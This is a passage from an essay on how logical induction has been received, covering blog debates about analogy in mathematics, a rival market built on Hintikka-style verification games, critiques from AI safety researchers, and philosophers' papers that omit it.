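About a week after the manuscript appeared, Yuan explained it on the *n*-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. One of the first comments came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had defended degrees of belief in mathematics in a 2003 book. He pointed out that the algorithm can't direct its effort at a chosen claim, and asked whether the reasons for a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture weren't among the most interesting parts of the subject.

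For Corfield, the most important of these reasons is analogy, and he took an example from Pólya. If a polynomial equals 1 at x = 0, it is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function (sin x)/x also equals 1 at 0, if we fill in the missing value there, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial with infinitely many roots and wrote

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

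The coefficient of x² on the right is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π², while the usual series for sin x gives −1/6. Euler correctly concluded that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, but the general theorem that justifies the factorisation came more than a century later, from Karl Weierstrass. The analogy can also mislead, since eˣ(sin x)/x has the same roots and also equals 1 at 0, but its coefficient of x² is +1/3. Corfield wanted to know why Euler trusted the analogy.

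Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor detects some analogies. Suppose an efficient program lists claims φ_n about one kind of object and ψ_n about another, and the two nearly always have the same truth value. Their prices must then converge, except where a difference between them makes the predictions more accurate. If φ_n costs 50 cents and ψ_n costs 90, for example, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 40 cents. The trader must pay out a dollar only when ψ_n is true and φ_n is false. If that happens in at most 5% of trades, the trader gains at least 35 cents per trade on average.

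The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies consist of matching lists of claims. An example from Ronnie Brown, also a mathematician, supports this doubt. Brown compares prime knots with prime numbers, but the analogy is between adding knots and multiplying numbers, not between individual knots and numbers.

Benson-Tilsen agreed with Shulman and added a second argument. If mathematicians have some mental procedure for making accurate guesses, then presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it, and a logical inductor must eventually do at least as well. This is a good defence of the criterion's strength, but it doesn't answer Corfield, who was asking what the procedure is. Yuan thought that question belonged mostly to cognitive science. He took the paper to be about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason, not how people do. However, Christiano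 and colleagues, who were also interested in how one ought to reason, later wanted explicit rules for heuristic arguments.

The mathematicians Terence Tao and John Baez commented more briefly. Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to build a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, but said it didn't yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality. Nate Soares, another coauthor of the paper, asked Baez which directions he would like to see explored, and the discussion ended there.

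### Bets that a game can settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, but raise three objections and propose a different kind of market.

They object first that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences with "for every" and "there is", so it can't relate "7 has property F" to "something has property F". This seems too strong, because "If 7 has property F, then something does" is a theorem, and once it is on the list, it is true in every plausible world. Logical induction does lack the Gaifman condition, which would tie the price of "something has property F" to the prices of all its instances together.

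Another objection is that a logical inductor depends on a chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic, but gives us no reason to believe that theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like the reason to be that traders who rely on good theories make money. They also think the method doesn't extend well beyond formal logic. A logical inductor can learn patterns in data, but here too it makes no special use of the structure of general claims.

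Their own proposal starts from ordinary bets. A bet on "Bob will die" can pay $1 when he dies. A bet on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. Neither arrangement works for the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture that for every m there is a pair of twin primes above m, because no single search for such pairs could confirm or refute it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for valuing bets can converge to the truth for every sentence of arithmetic, because such a rule would violate Tarski's theorem. For example, one rule values a bet on day t by checking the claim only for numbers up to t. This rule fails for the claim "some number is at least as large as every number". The claim is false, but it holds among the numbers up to t because t is the largest of them, so the rule values the bet at $1 every day.

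They instead settle bets with a game adapted from Hintikka. The holder of the bet plays the Verifier and an opponent plays the Falsifier. At each "for every" the Falsifier chooses some numbers, and at each "there is" the Verifier does. When no quantifiers remain, a calculation determines whether the result is true, and the Verifier receives $1 if it is. In a bet on the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might choose 1,000,000, and the Verifier could then win by answering with the larger twin primes 1,000,037 and 1,000,039. The market price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play the Verifier.

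This price can differ greatly from a credence. For the opposite claim, that there is a number above which no twin primes exist, the Verifier has to name the number first. Someone who is 90% confident of the claim but has no idea where the last pair is should pay much less than 90 cents, because the Falsifier might well find a pair above whatever number they name. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept this consequence and connect it with constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires a way of finding it.

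The game does address their second and third objections. The players don't have to agree on a theory, and a trader who uses set theory to choose better moves will profit. The last step can also be an observation instead of a calculation, so traders could also bet on general claims about the world in the same market. But Hacking's bets that pay on discovery have a similar weakness because their prices depend partly on what people can find. Logical induction still gives a more direct answer to how likely the twin prime conjecture is to be true.

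### Missing upper bounds

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) criticise logical induction, though Critch himself co-wrote the paper that introduced it. They want a theory that predicts which problems a reasoner with given computing resources can and can't solve. They give the analogy of a law student who fails an exam. We would conclude that the exam was too hard for a student who has a poor memory and reads slowly, but we might suspect a lack of motivation if the student has an excellent memory and reads fast. To draw similar conclusions about an AI system, or to judge how much computing power it can safely have, we would need to know the limits of its abilities.

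Logical induction sets only a minimum for what a logical inductor knows, because the inductor may know far more than its traders have time to work out. Critch and Krueger also complain that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. They still count it as progress, partly because, unlike many earlier models, it doesn't treat the output of a fixed calculation as a random event. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Demski, describes logical induction as "an early attempt" to extend Solomonoff's theory of prediction to mathematical uncertainty.

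More recently, *Math for AI safety* recommended logical induction to mathematicians in a discussion of programs that read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A practical version can search only for proofs up to some length, and it either finds one or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent will cooperate" while the search continues. The survey calls this "one answer" to the problem of logical uncertainty but doesn't develop it further. The discussion ends with an open problem about the lengths of proofs.

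### Philosophers who don't cite it

Five works by philosophers and logicians on closely related problems, all written after 2016, do not cite logical induction. The table shows whether each cites three older authors whom Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss.

| | Hacking | Garber | Gaifman | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogramaci, *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* | Yes | No | No | No |
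| Skipper and Bjerring, late draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pettigrew, 2020 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elga and Rayo, 2021 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mercier and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers who don't cite logical induction haven't necessarily rejected it. Dogramaci also leaves out Garber and Gaifman, and nobody would infer that he had considered and dismissed their theories. Five bibliographies are also too few to show how often philosophers in general cite logical induction. Corfield's comments show that at least one philosopher engaged with it as soon as it appeared.

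Some of the omissions of logical induction are still surprising. Skipper and Bjerring write that there is still no satisfying way to avoid logical omniscience within a Bayesian framework, and support this by criticising Garber, Hacking and Hintikka for either demanding too much logical ability or permitting complete incompetence. Logical induction would have been a useful fourth case, because it permits incompetence on any given day but not forever. Elga and Rayo list ten works on probabilistic versions of the problem but leave out logical induction, which would fit the description.

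Mercier and colleagues had perhaps the strongest reason to discuss logical induction. They end by saying that they are "still unsure how to define a computable probability function" that learns logically. They suggest requiring only that someone who has learned A, and that A implies B, be certain of B. A logical inductor's conditional prices are computable and meet this requirement in the limit.

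They place their work near a programme, often called computable Bayesianism, that Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando have developed. It studies agents whose initial credences a program can compute, and asks when these agents approach the truth, or agree with one another, as they see more data. Much of it relies on algorithmic randomness. Roughly, a sequence of data is random for an agent if no computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts on it at the agent's odds without going into debt. If the agent thinks a coin is fair, a sequence that alternates between heads and tails isn't random, because a bettor who stakes everything on the pattern turns $1 into more than $1 million in 20 tosses. In suitable settings, an agent's credences approach the truth on every sequence that is random for that agent, and two agents who agree about which sequences are random come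 to agree in their predictions.

Like logical induction, this programme tests an agent against bettors with limited computing abilities. But its agents are mainly uncertain about future data, whereas a logical inductor can also be uncertain about what follows from what it already knows.

### Possible reasons for the silence

Any explanation of these omissions is conjecture. Philosophers may have missed logical induction partly because it appeared in a long manuscript by AI researchers and a conference paper without proofs. The four papers on logical omniscience in the table also form a small circle, each citing at least one of the others. But these factors can't be the whole explanation, because Elga and Rayo do cite technical work on AI. One paper they cite, on how a program should select its computations, is also among those Soares recommended to Baez on the blog.

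Timing may matter more for Elga and Rayo. They thank an audience from 2008, so they had probably settled on much of their approach before logical induction existed.

Pettigrew, Elga and Rayo may also have been asking different questions from those that logical induction addresses. Pettigrew asks whether a student may doubt a formula before completing its truth table, and what the student should believe immediately afterwards. Elga and Rayo want to assess a decision that Watson has to make now. Logical induction permits almost any answer to such questions because it restricts credences only over an infinite series of days, so a philosopher who knew the theory well could reasonably have left it out.

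Mercier and colleagues come close to making this objection to their own probabilities, which a program can only approach. They consider Keynes's remark that "in the long run, we are all dead" too hasty, since scientists often rely on statistical methods whose guarantees hold only for very large samples. But this is sensible only when scientists know that the error shrinks at a reasonable rate. Without such a rate, Mercier and colleagues find these probabilities "wholly unsatisfying", and logical inductors don't have a useful one either.
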